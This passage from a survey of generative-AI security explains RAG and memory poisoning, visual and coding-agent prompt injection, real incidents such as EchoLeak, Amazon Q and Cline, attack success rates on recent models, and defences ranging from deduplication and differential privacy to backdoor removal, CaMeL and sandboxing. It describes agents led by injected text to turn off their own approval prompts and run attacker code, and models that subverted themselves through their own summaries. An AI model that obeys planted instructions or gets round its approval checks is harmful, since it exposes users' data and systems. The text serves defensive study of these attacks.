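It then passes the few highest-scoring documents, often five, to the model together with the question. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

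In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues planted false documents in such stores. Each document had to score high enough for the search program to select it, and then had to lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the stores contained millions of passages (about 2.7 million in one case).

The attack is less surprising than that percentage suggests. The search program passed only five documents to the model, so the planted ones could take all five places, and the model might never see a document with the right answer. The size of the store hardly matters if the planted documents match the question better than the genuine ones. The attacker also has to know roughly what people will ask and be able to add documents. Adding documents is easy with a public wiki but much harder with a company's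 contract archive.

Despite its name, this attack works through the documents the model is given at query time, not through its training data. Deleting those documents stops the false answers at once, even if the organization keeps the same model, while replacing the model may not stop them. When the training data itself is poisoned, the planted behavior stays in the model's weights even after the developer deletes every poisoned file. Planted documents also take effect as soon as the search program indexes them, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the next round of training.

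### Saved memories

Saved memory is harder to classify. Some assistants write notes about a user, such as a dietary restriction or preferred programming language, and read them in later conversations. If a hostile web page gets an assistant to save a false note, the effect can last for months after the user closes the page.

In 2024, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a memory planted in ChatGPT could make the Mac version of the app send the user's later conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but he reported that untrusted content could still plant memories.

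Companies have since used the method for advertising. In February 2026 Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These figures count attempts and don't measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

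A planted memory resembles a backdoor in that it persists, can affect unrelated conversations, and can stay inactive until a certain subject comes up, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The product adds the memory to $d$ each time, and the user can remove the problem by deleting it. It is therefore output manipulation whose effect lasts beyond one conversation. If the developer later trains a model on those conversations, the memory could also become poisoned training data.

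Sometimes a model writes the text that misleads it. Agents on long tasks run out of room for input, so they summarize their work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, highlights a report in which OpenAI caught models in training deliberately subverting themselves through these summaries. He calls the result "self-generated prompt injections." This isn't an attack in the usual sense, since no outsider is involved, but it works the same way as a planted memory because the model later reads the text as part of its input.

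### Prompts and pictures for image generators

Image services often check a prompt before generating an image. The filter and the generator may process words differently, so a prompt can pass the filter even though the generator's text encoder turns it into numbers close to those for a forbidden request. In *SneakyPrompt* (2023), Yuchen Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searched for such prompts, and it got past the filter of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time.

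A service can also check the finished picture, which should work however the user phrased the prompt. But such a filter catches only what its makers designed it to detect. Javier Rando and colleagues found in 2022 that Stable Diffusion's filter checked for sexual content but not violence. Both studies examined products that newer ones have replaced, so they show how such filters can fail, but not how often current ones do.

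Someone who edits a photograph with AI gives the model a picture as well as a prompt, and the picture can interfere with the edit. PhotoGuard, published in 2023 by Hadi Salman and colleagues, lets people protect photographs of themselves this way. It looks for a small change $\delta$ to a photograph $x$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

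where $E$ is the editor's compression step and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the compressed version of something else, such as a plain gray picture. The photograph looks normal to people, but the editor works from numbers that describe gray, so the edited picture bears little relation to the original. A more expensive version calculates the change through the noise-removal steps as well and steers the edited picture toward a target of the protector's choice.

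PhotoGuard alters a photograph so that a model's edits of it are spoiled, but it has no effect on the model itself or on edits of other photographs. Nightshade uses nearly the same calculation to corrupt models that train on the altered picture. PhotoGuard's changes were calculated using the editor's own weights, so there is less reason to expect them to work against a commercial editor whose weights are secret. Protection may also not last, since Pleimling and colleagues removed six kinds of it with ordinary image-editing models.

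Words in a picture can also change a model's output. CLIP, the model that connects pictures and captions, responds to words as well as to objects. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A model that follows instructions can treat a note in a picture as a command.

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a model can read text in a picture even when the user cannot see it. Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The firm made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable text once shrunk. With one of these, it got Google's command-line assistant to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The assistant was set to act without asking for confirmation.

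Image editors that understand arrows, circles and handwritten notes are open to a related attack. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) reports success rates of up to 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 when the forbidden request was in the picture instead of the text prompt. The user supplied the picture, so these attacks are jailbreaks. The editors would presumably also follow marks that a stranger had left in a picture, but the tests didn't cover that.

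### From a repository to a command

Besides the programmer's request, a coding agent reads source files, error messages, bug reports and documentation pages, many of them written by strangers. Its input also includes descriptions of its tools. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through MCP, a common standard for connecting tools to models.

In 2025, Rehberger found a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let attackers run commands through text the agent read. An attacker could put an instruction in a file or web page that the agent would read while working on something else. The instruction led the agent to change one line of a settings file in the programmer's project, which turned off requests for approval. The agent could then run the attacker's commands without asking. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

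More recent attacks can work without an obviously harmful instruction. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) asked the coding agent only to summarize a repository. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own code on somebody else's computer.) A short text in the repository drew the agent into solving a puzzle, which led it to download and run code it hadn't properly checked. In two of ten runs, the agent inspected the program more carefully and refused to run it, and in four the product's safety classifiers reacted. A week later, veganmosfet reported similar behavior with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

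Models resist attacks in different ways. In tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received nearly the same safety score, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 noticed an injected instruction, it said so and explained its refusal. A score that counts only successful attacks doesn't show whether the user still got any work done.

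Agents can also follow instructions left for other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and a simulated message board filled with requests to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

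### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Researchers found and reported many of the best-known flaws of this kind before anyone is known to have exploited them. EchoLeak, disclosed in June 2025, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak as allowing injected text to extract data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

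Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot that also needed no click. The hostile instructions arrived encrypted and the model decrypted them with its own tools, so a filter checking the incoming text would have found only meaningless characters. Adversa AI sells security testing, so it has a reason to publicize such findings.

Other cases involved real attackers. In July 2025 someone got a hostile prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant with nearly a million installations. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon said no customer resources were affected, and an error in the attacker's code apparently kept the prompt from working. This was closer to tampering with a product than to leaving text on a web page, because the prompt came with the software.

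The clearest real attack using indirect injection is probably the one on Cline, another coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. A researcher had shown that someone could take control of this agent through text in a report's title and expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. An attacker apparently used this route to publish an unauthorized version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. It installed another AI agent on their computers. That agent wasn't malicious in itself, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

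### Why the number of attempts matters

As with extraction, an attacker who can try many times, for example by sending a thousand emails, is more likely to succeed at least once. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^n$. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

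Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on an older model in a test by the security firm Gray Swan: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would rise from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the one weak scenario and failed in the rest. The overall rate is therefore about 10%, compared with 63% for independent attempts that each have a 1% chance.

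A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios. VentureBeat reported that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Anthropic's later version of this test has 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. The higher figure therefore probably means that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in each of 11 scenarios, not that 78.6% of all attempts did.

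### Success rates in late 2026

The most useful figures for comparing companies come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers. It grew out of a public competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people tried to make agents leak data, destroy files or make unwanted payments. For the version Anthropic used, Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and spread them over 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance of at least one successful attack within the given number of attempts.

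| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | Not given | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | Not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Not given | 27.0% |

The figures for the two GPT models come from OpenAI, which used 1,810 attacks, and the others come from Anthropic. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on but the Claude models without their special protections against injection. This makes the Claude results more impressive, though both companies chose which results to publish.

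The results also depend on the version of the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed how its other safety filters operated during the test.

All these attacks were written in advance. Anthropic warns that such a test can give false confidence, so it also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then made a stronger version by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering. The probes in the last column check incoming text for injected instructions as an extra safeguard.

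| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change to the model or the scenarios, so these rates depend on the attacker as much as on the model. Even with probes, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against every model in the table. But it had practiced on the same scenarios, while a real attacker usually knows the target less well and risks discovery with each attempt.

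The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives requests that a safety filter flags as possible hacking. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these requests, which implies that roughly nine in ten of them succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. This is a good result, but the filter may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8 and left easier ones for Fable 5.1.

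Agents that use a computer's graphical interface did much better against Shade than coding agents. Two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of the 14 scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was higher for computer use (4.1%) than for coding (0.3%). The two tests therefore don't consistently show which kind of agent is easier to attack.

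Anthropic tested attacks on web-browsing agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and with the product's strongest safeguards, none did. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so a new attack aimed at the current system might do better.

OpenAI also reports that, in internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% would still give an attacker about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, resisted 97.13% according to Cross, which would raise that chance to about 95%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the models had already been trained against a similar attacker. *GPT-Red*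 (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used tests.

Outside researchers continue to find attacks that the companies' tests miss. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares two tests of Claude Code with its automatic safety checks on. A firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, though in a small sample. He set up the situation so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful.

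The security company PromptArmor describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, as Anthropic and OpenAI have in reporting low attack success rates, but a single working attack shows that a model isn't immune.

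## Defences against extraction, poisoning and manipulation

Developers can make extraction harder by deleting repeated material before training. A program gives each document or picture a short fingerprint, called a hash, and keeps one item per fingerprint. It finds near-copies by comparing overlapping phrases, or lists of numbers that describe what a picture shows, and drops anything above a chosen similarity. Developers do this only once, and they recover some of the computation by no longer training on repeats.

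Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorized text about a tenth as often. Results for image models vary more. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-copies from CIFAR-10 and retrained their small diffusion models, the number of images they could recover fell from 1,280 to 986. Stable Diffusion improved much more after its developers removed near-duplicates for the second version. In Webster's tests, exact copying almost disappeared in that version, but nearly half the copied templates remained.

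Deduplication misses templates because it compares whole pictures, and photographs of one room with different carpets may all fall just under the similarity limit. A lower limit would catch them but would also delete many pictures that merely look alike. Similarly, a copied function with new variable names can pass a text comparison. Deduplication also can't protect a letter or photograph that appears only once.

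### Training with a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the finished model. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller value of the parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. The tiny number $\delta$ allows for rare failures. Suppose a model trained without a certain photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a copy of it. Ignoring $\delta$, adding the photograph to the training data can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million if $\varepsilon$ is 2, but to at most 2.2% if $\varepsilon$ is 10.

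The training program gets this guarantee by capping each example's influence on every update and then adding random noise, but the noise also hides details that the model needs. When Nasr and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, training failed even with $\varepsilon$ around 50, which is so high that the guarantee means almost nothing. In 2023, Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did better by first training on public pictures without privacy protection. They improved the best FID score for private CIFAR-10 models from 26.2 to 9.8. FID measures the difference between generated and real pictures, so lower is better, and ordinary diffusion models score about 2 or 3.

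Google trained the text model VaultGemma (2025), which has 1 billion weights, from scratch using differential privacy with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data. However, it judged the model only about as useful as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that differential privacy also reduced memorization in code models, with little loss of programming ability.

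Duplicates in the training data weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. If a password appears in five training examples, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that password is five times as large, so an $\varepsilon$ of 2 becomes 10. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates.

### Blocking copies in the output

A service can compare each answer with an index of protected text and block matches. GitHub Copilot's optional filter does this by comparing each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. The check takes little compute and needs no change to the model.

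Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a perfect filter for exact matches still allows a lot of copying. Models that could not repeat a passage exactly often produced it with small changes, and a user could get past Copilot's filter by asking for a different style. For the passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested, blocking Fitzgerald's exact words would still allow two close variants, which together were more likely to appear than the original. Such filters would also miss most of the functions that Meeus and colleagues found reproduced in different words.

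Filters that match more loosely catch more copies but also block common phrases and standard code. Filters can also leak information, because a user can infer from a blocked answer that the text is probably in the index. Exact comparison is almost useless for images, so a service would have to measure similarity against every protected image.

### Steering image generators away from copies

Several methods published in 2026 act while a diffusion model is still removing noise. Some of them adjust cross-attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the prompt influences each part of the picture. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, found that memorized prompts often concentrate this influence on a few tokens. Their method looks for tokens that receive unusually strong attention and weakens them. It then combines three noise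 estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{soft}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}}) - r\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The model makes the first estimate without a prompt, the second with the weakened prompt and the third with the original prompt. The last term pushes the picture away from what the original prompt would produce. If the three estimates for one value are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, with $s$ at 7 and $r$ at 1, the result is 0.5, whereas ordinary guidance of the same strength would give 3.0.

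The table shows the average similarity to the training image on SSCD, where identical pictures score 1.

| Model and type of copying | No defense | Best earlier method | Zhao and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, exact copies | 0.875 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, templates | 0.776 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, templates | 0.735 | 0.260 | 0.193 |

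Templates are again the harder case. On version 1.4, the method did slightly worse than an earlier one, although the margins of error overlap. The pictures also matched their prompts less closely. The researchers chose settings that allowed some of this loss. Part of it is unavoidable because a memorized picture usually fits its caption very well.

Zhao and colleagues warn that averaging over weakly memorized examples makes such methods look better than they are. For example, half the test pictures might score 0.9 without a defence and the other half 0.3. A method that lowers the first half to 0.7 and leaves the second unchanged brings the average to 0.5, which looks safe, although half the pictures are still close copies. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues tested only prompts whose pictures scored above 0.7 without a defence.

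In *Broken Memories*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead measure the size of each noise-removal step. Memorized prompts make the picture change by unusually large amounts, which fits the overshoot that Kim, Kim and Lee described. The normal range is set from 50 ordinary prompts, and the program pulls the picture back whenever it leaves that range. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, no picture scored above 0.5 on SSCD after this correction. The test included all 500 of Webster's memorized prompts. Some of these are only weakly memorized, but that can't explain a rate of zero, because the strongly memorized pictures also had to fall below the limit. The correction added 0.013 seconds to the 1.744 seconds an image normally takes, while one competing method took 50 seconds per image.

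Weakening the prompt can produce a picture that doesn't match what the user asked for. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026), Joo, Kim and colleagues therefore spread attention over neighboring words and then double the words' total influence, so the word that triggers the copy loses influence while the prompt as a whole gains it. With one of their settings, a word that had all the attention drops to 40% after spreading and rises to 80% after doubling. They also reduce the influence of the repeated end markers that Kim and No linked to copying. At the same similarity to the training images, their pictures matched the prompt slightly better than those from a rival method (0.273 against 0.265). The same settings reduced template copying in DeepFloyd IF, a model with a different text encoder.

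A defence may need to act within the first few steps of image generation, because a copy can be hard to avoid after that. In one example from *Steering Away from Memorization* (Karnik, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model used the prompt for only two steps and still reproduced a training image. Their program learns to adjust the prompt's encoding before this happens. It relies on an indirect warning signal, and Karnik and colleagues state that avoiding the signal does not guarantee avoiding a copy.

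These methods leave the memorized picture in the weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch them off, so they only protect a model that is run as a service. In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead pruned FLUX, a newer generator, removing parts it did not need for 256 neutral prompts. For anime prompts, GPT-4o detected protected content in 69% to 79% of the original models' pictures, compared with 30% after medium pruning and 16% after strong pruning, but strong pruning visibly lowered quality, with FID rising from about 32 to 39. The test covered recognizable characters but not copies of particular training images.

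### Checking data and model files

Training data filters remove material that looks suspicious, so careful attackers make poisoned data resemble legitimate data. The quality filters that Graf and colleagues tested stopped about 95% of planted comments, but mostly because comments make poor training text. A false claim in a well-written article could pass. Detectors work best when their developers know the attack in advance, as LightShed's developers did with Nightshade. Stricter filters also remove honest but unusual data.

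Records of where data came from (its provenance) can help developers detect and trace poisoned data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues proposed that publishers of image lists include a hash of every picture. Developers who download a picture can then detect whether a new owner of the web domain has replaced it, though the check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to revert bad edits. If developers later find a poisoned document, good records let them trace everything else from the same source. But these records can't show whether the original page was trustworthy.

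A publisher can similarly sign a finished model by computing a hash of its files and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the check would fail if someone edited a few neurons in a signed model to add a backdoor. It would not detect a backdoor that the publisher planted before signing. Both hashes and signatures work for any kind of model and require few resources.

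Microsoft also scans prominent models in its Foundry service for malware. These scans can find hostile code in a model file but not a backdoor in the weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft's researchers have called for stricter checks. However, weights are much harder to inspect than code because nobody can read them line by line.

### Scanning for backdoors

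*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses data extraction to find backdoor triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorized text. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests whether they cause the unusual attention patterns and output probabilities that triggers produce. The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers, and the user does not need to know what the backdoor does.

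The scanner needs access to the model, so it doesn't work on proprietary ones (The Hacker News, 2026). A search for phrases would presumably also struggle with backdoors like AISLE's, which respond to a concept rather than fixed words. In image generators, BadBlocks hid most triggers from a detector based on attention maps.

### Disabling a backdoor

Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy for a suspicious model, can leave a backdoor intact. Training corrects errors on the examples it uses, and the backdoor causes no errors on clean examples because they don't contain the trigger. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested this with five types of backdoor that made models refuse harmless requests. The average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 82.0% before further training of all the weights on 200 clean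 examples and 82.7% after. More data may not help either. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three full stages of clean post-training, and *Simulate and Eliminate* cites Anthropic's finding that safety training also failed to remove one.

Ordinary benchmarks don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LoRA-Patch* about adapters, small sets of additional weights that people download to customize a model. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss damage that remains after a repair. Li and Kim tested fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use and then trains the rest on clean data. It restored a backdoored Llama 2 7B to the clean model's average of 66.3% on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, however, the repaired model scored 12.7%, no better than before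 the repair, while the clean model scored 23.0%. A model repaired with Li and Kim's own method scored 17.6% on these problems.

This method begins by planting more backdoors. The researchers make six copies of the suspicious model, train each to respond to a different invented trigger, and train a matching clean copy for each. For each pair, they calculate

$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}$$

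where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Both members of a pair start from the same suspicious model, so most of what they share cancels out, including any original backdoor. Parts of the network that change strongly and in the same direction for all six triggers probably help connect triggers to behavior in general. The researchers reset those parts, about 3% of one type of layer in the 7-billion-weight model, and repair the damage with 200 clean examples.

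This defence lowered the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 82.0% to 6.7% on Llama 2 7B, but only from about 88% to 26.5% on the 13-billion-weight version. The researchers report similar trends for code models with backdoors that insert malicious code. Training a dozen extra copies is affordable for a small model but would be expensive for a leading one.

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a news report from November, covered this work and two other methods and said that attack success fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. The qualification "in some tests" matters because the 26.5% is above that range. One of the other methods is for developers who fear that their own training data contains poison. They add several specialized blocks to the model and train it so that any backdoor ends up in one of them,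 then turn that block off before release. In most tests on four families of models, this reduced attack success from 100% to 10% or less. The method can't help someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

The remaining method edits a poisoned adapter directly. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested several defenses of this type. In the simplest one, the defender compares the adapter's output with and without an added phrase, finds the main direction $u$ in which the output changes, and removes it from one of the adapter's two matrices:

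$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})\,B$$

If $u$ is $(1, 0)$, removing the component along $u$ changes a column of $B$ from $(5, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$. The edit took less than five seconds and lowered attack success from 60.4% to zero. The defender did not need to know the trigger, because adding harmless polite phrases such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction.

Then Fu and Gao trained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was back to 92% to 100% for most of the defenses they tested, including the method from the news report and LoRA-Patch, which Huo and colleagues can build in 20 seconds. An ordinary model showed no backdoor after one pass over the same examples, so the edited adapters had kept traces of the old backdoor. But the ordinary model's rate also reached 100% after two passes, so these traces save only one pass for an attacker who can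 get five poisoned examples into somebody's later training. Fu and Gao's own defense kept the rate near zero after one pass and at 43% after two, in tests on small models.

Other defenders need information they may not have. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by shifting their internal activity in a particular direction during use. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better than random ones, but one calculated from general questions did not. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) avoids the problem by planting a backdoor with a known trigger and training the model to ignore it, which may also weaken an unknown backdoor.

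*CleanGen* compares two models' token probabilities during generation, without changing the weights. If the suspected model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, CleanGen uses the second model's token instead. Chen and Shokri used nearly the same comparison to extract training data. CleanGen requires a second model that the same attacker has not poisoned, and running it adds computation to every answer.

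### Separating instructions from data

Companies train their models to give web pages less authority than the user, and they add classifiers to detect injected instructions. In Anthropic's coding tests, such classifiers made the stronger automated attacker much less successful against most models but never stopped it completely. Attackers can also adapt to specific defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks designed for each, and most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

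CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses ordinary software to keep the user's instructions separate from untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model processes the untrusted emails or pages but can't use any tools, and returns only the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against fixed rules before every action. If a hostile email supplies a new recipient for a private file and the second model returns that address, a rule can still stop the transfer.

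An agent with this protection completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without it. The design can't prevent a false product review from misleading a summary of the page, because the summary is supposed to depend on the page's content. It is also less suited to coding agents, which often can't plan their next step until they have read an error message that may contain hostile text. Image editors that follow handwritten notes would need a way to tell the user's marks from a stranger's, and nobody seems to have tested one.

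### Limiting actions and asking for approval

A developer can assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they do. An agent that reads hostile text can leak a secret only if it also has access to the secret and a way to send it out. Willison recommends never combining these three capabilities in one agent. An agent that summarizes public web pages doesn't need access to the user's email, and one that sorts bug reports doesn't need access to the credentials for publishing software. The attack on Cline exploited that second kind of unnecessary access.

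Coding agents can run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the operating system blocks access to files outside it and to unapproved websites. These limits hold whatever the model outputs, provided that the sandbox has no flaws. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced approval requests in its own use of Claude Code by 84%. That figure measures convenience rather than how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A drawback is that some legitimate tasks, such as installing a program from a new site, need an exception.

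The product can ask for the user's approval before consequential actions, such as making a payment or deleting files. This works only if the agent can't turn off these requests, as it did in Rehberger's attack on GitHub Copilot by editing a file. People also get used to approving. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, though most requests are probably harmless. Users are likely to pay more attention if the product always asks about a short list of actions than if it asks before every command. Even an attentive user may approve an attack like veganmosfet's, in which each step looked like a reasonable part of the job. Code allows further checks, such as tests and proofs, before anyone runs it.

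### Which defenses researchers have tested

"Untested" in the table means there seems to be no published measurement of how well the defence stops the attack. Companies may have unpublished results.

| Defense | Text | Images | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing duplicates | Tested | Tested; many templates remain | Untested |
| Differential privacy | Tested | Tested; large loss of quality | Tested |
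| Blocking exact copies | Tested; misses near-copies | Not applicable | Tested; misses near-copies |
| Steering noise removal | Not applicable | Tested on diffusion models | Not applicable |
| Filtering training data | Tested | Tested | Tested; misses disguised flaws |
| Provenance records | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Signed model files | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Scanning for or disabling backdoors | Tested on open models | Tested; BadBlocks evaded one detector | Tested on open models |
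| Separating instructions from data | Tested | Untested | Tested |
| Limiting permissions | Tested as part of CaMeL | Not applicable to a model that only returns pictures | Untested |
| Asking for approval | Untested | Not applicable to a model that only returns pictures | Tested; one attack turned it off |

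## Are the security risks of code models the same as those of text and image generators?

An argument that the risks are the same must assume that developers train all three kinds of model in similar ways on similarly open data, that the same attacks therefore work on all of them, that a successful attack does similar harm in each case, and that people are equally likely to notice it. Ji and colleagues assert only that code models share known weaknesses with other generative systems.

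The premises about training and attacks concern how often an attack succeeds. The other two concern what happens afterwards. For harm that continues over time,

$$\text{total harm} \approx \text{successful attacks} \times \text{damage per day} \times \text{days until someone stops it}$$

A flaw that does the same damage every week does about 52 times as much in a year as in a week. Code models could therefore be as easy to attack as chatbots and still carry a very different risk, if the flaws in their output last longer.

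### Do the same attacks work?

Text and code models meet the first premise because many models generate both. They also share training data. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte training dataset, contains 95 gigabytes from GitHub and 32 from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, according to Ji and colleagues. One planted answer on such a site could put a false explanation and a flawed program into the same model. Image generators also learn from the open web, but they use captioned pictures, and many learn to remove noise instead of predicting tokens.

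Attacks on text models carry over to code models almost unchanged. An attacker can prompt the model with the opening of a file instead of a letter, or hide an instruction in a bug report instead of an email. The attacks transfer less well to image generators, even those that predict tokens as language models do. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran membership tests designed for language models, unmodified, on eleven autoregressive image models. With the tests set to wrongly flag 1% of images outside the training set, the best one detected 16.68% of the training images for VAR-d30, the largest model. For nine of the other ten models, no test detected more than 6.27%.

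The tests missed something that language models don't have. These image models train both with and without a class label, such as "lemon," so an attacker can compare the two predictions:

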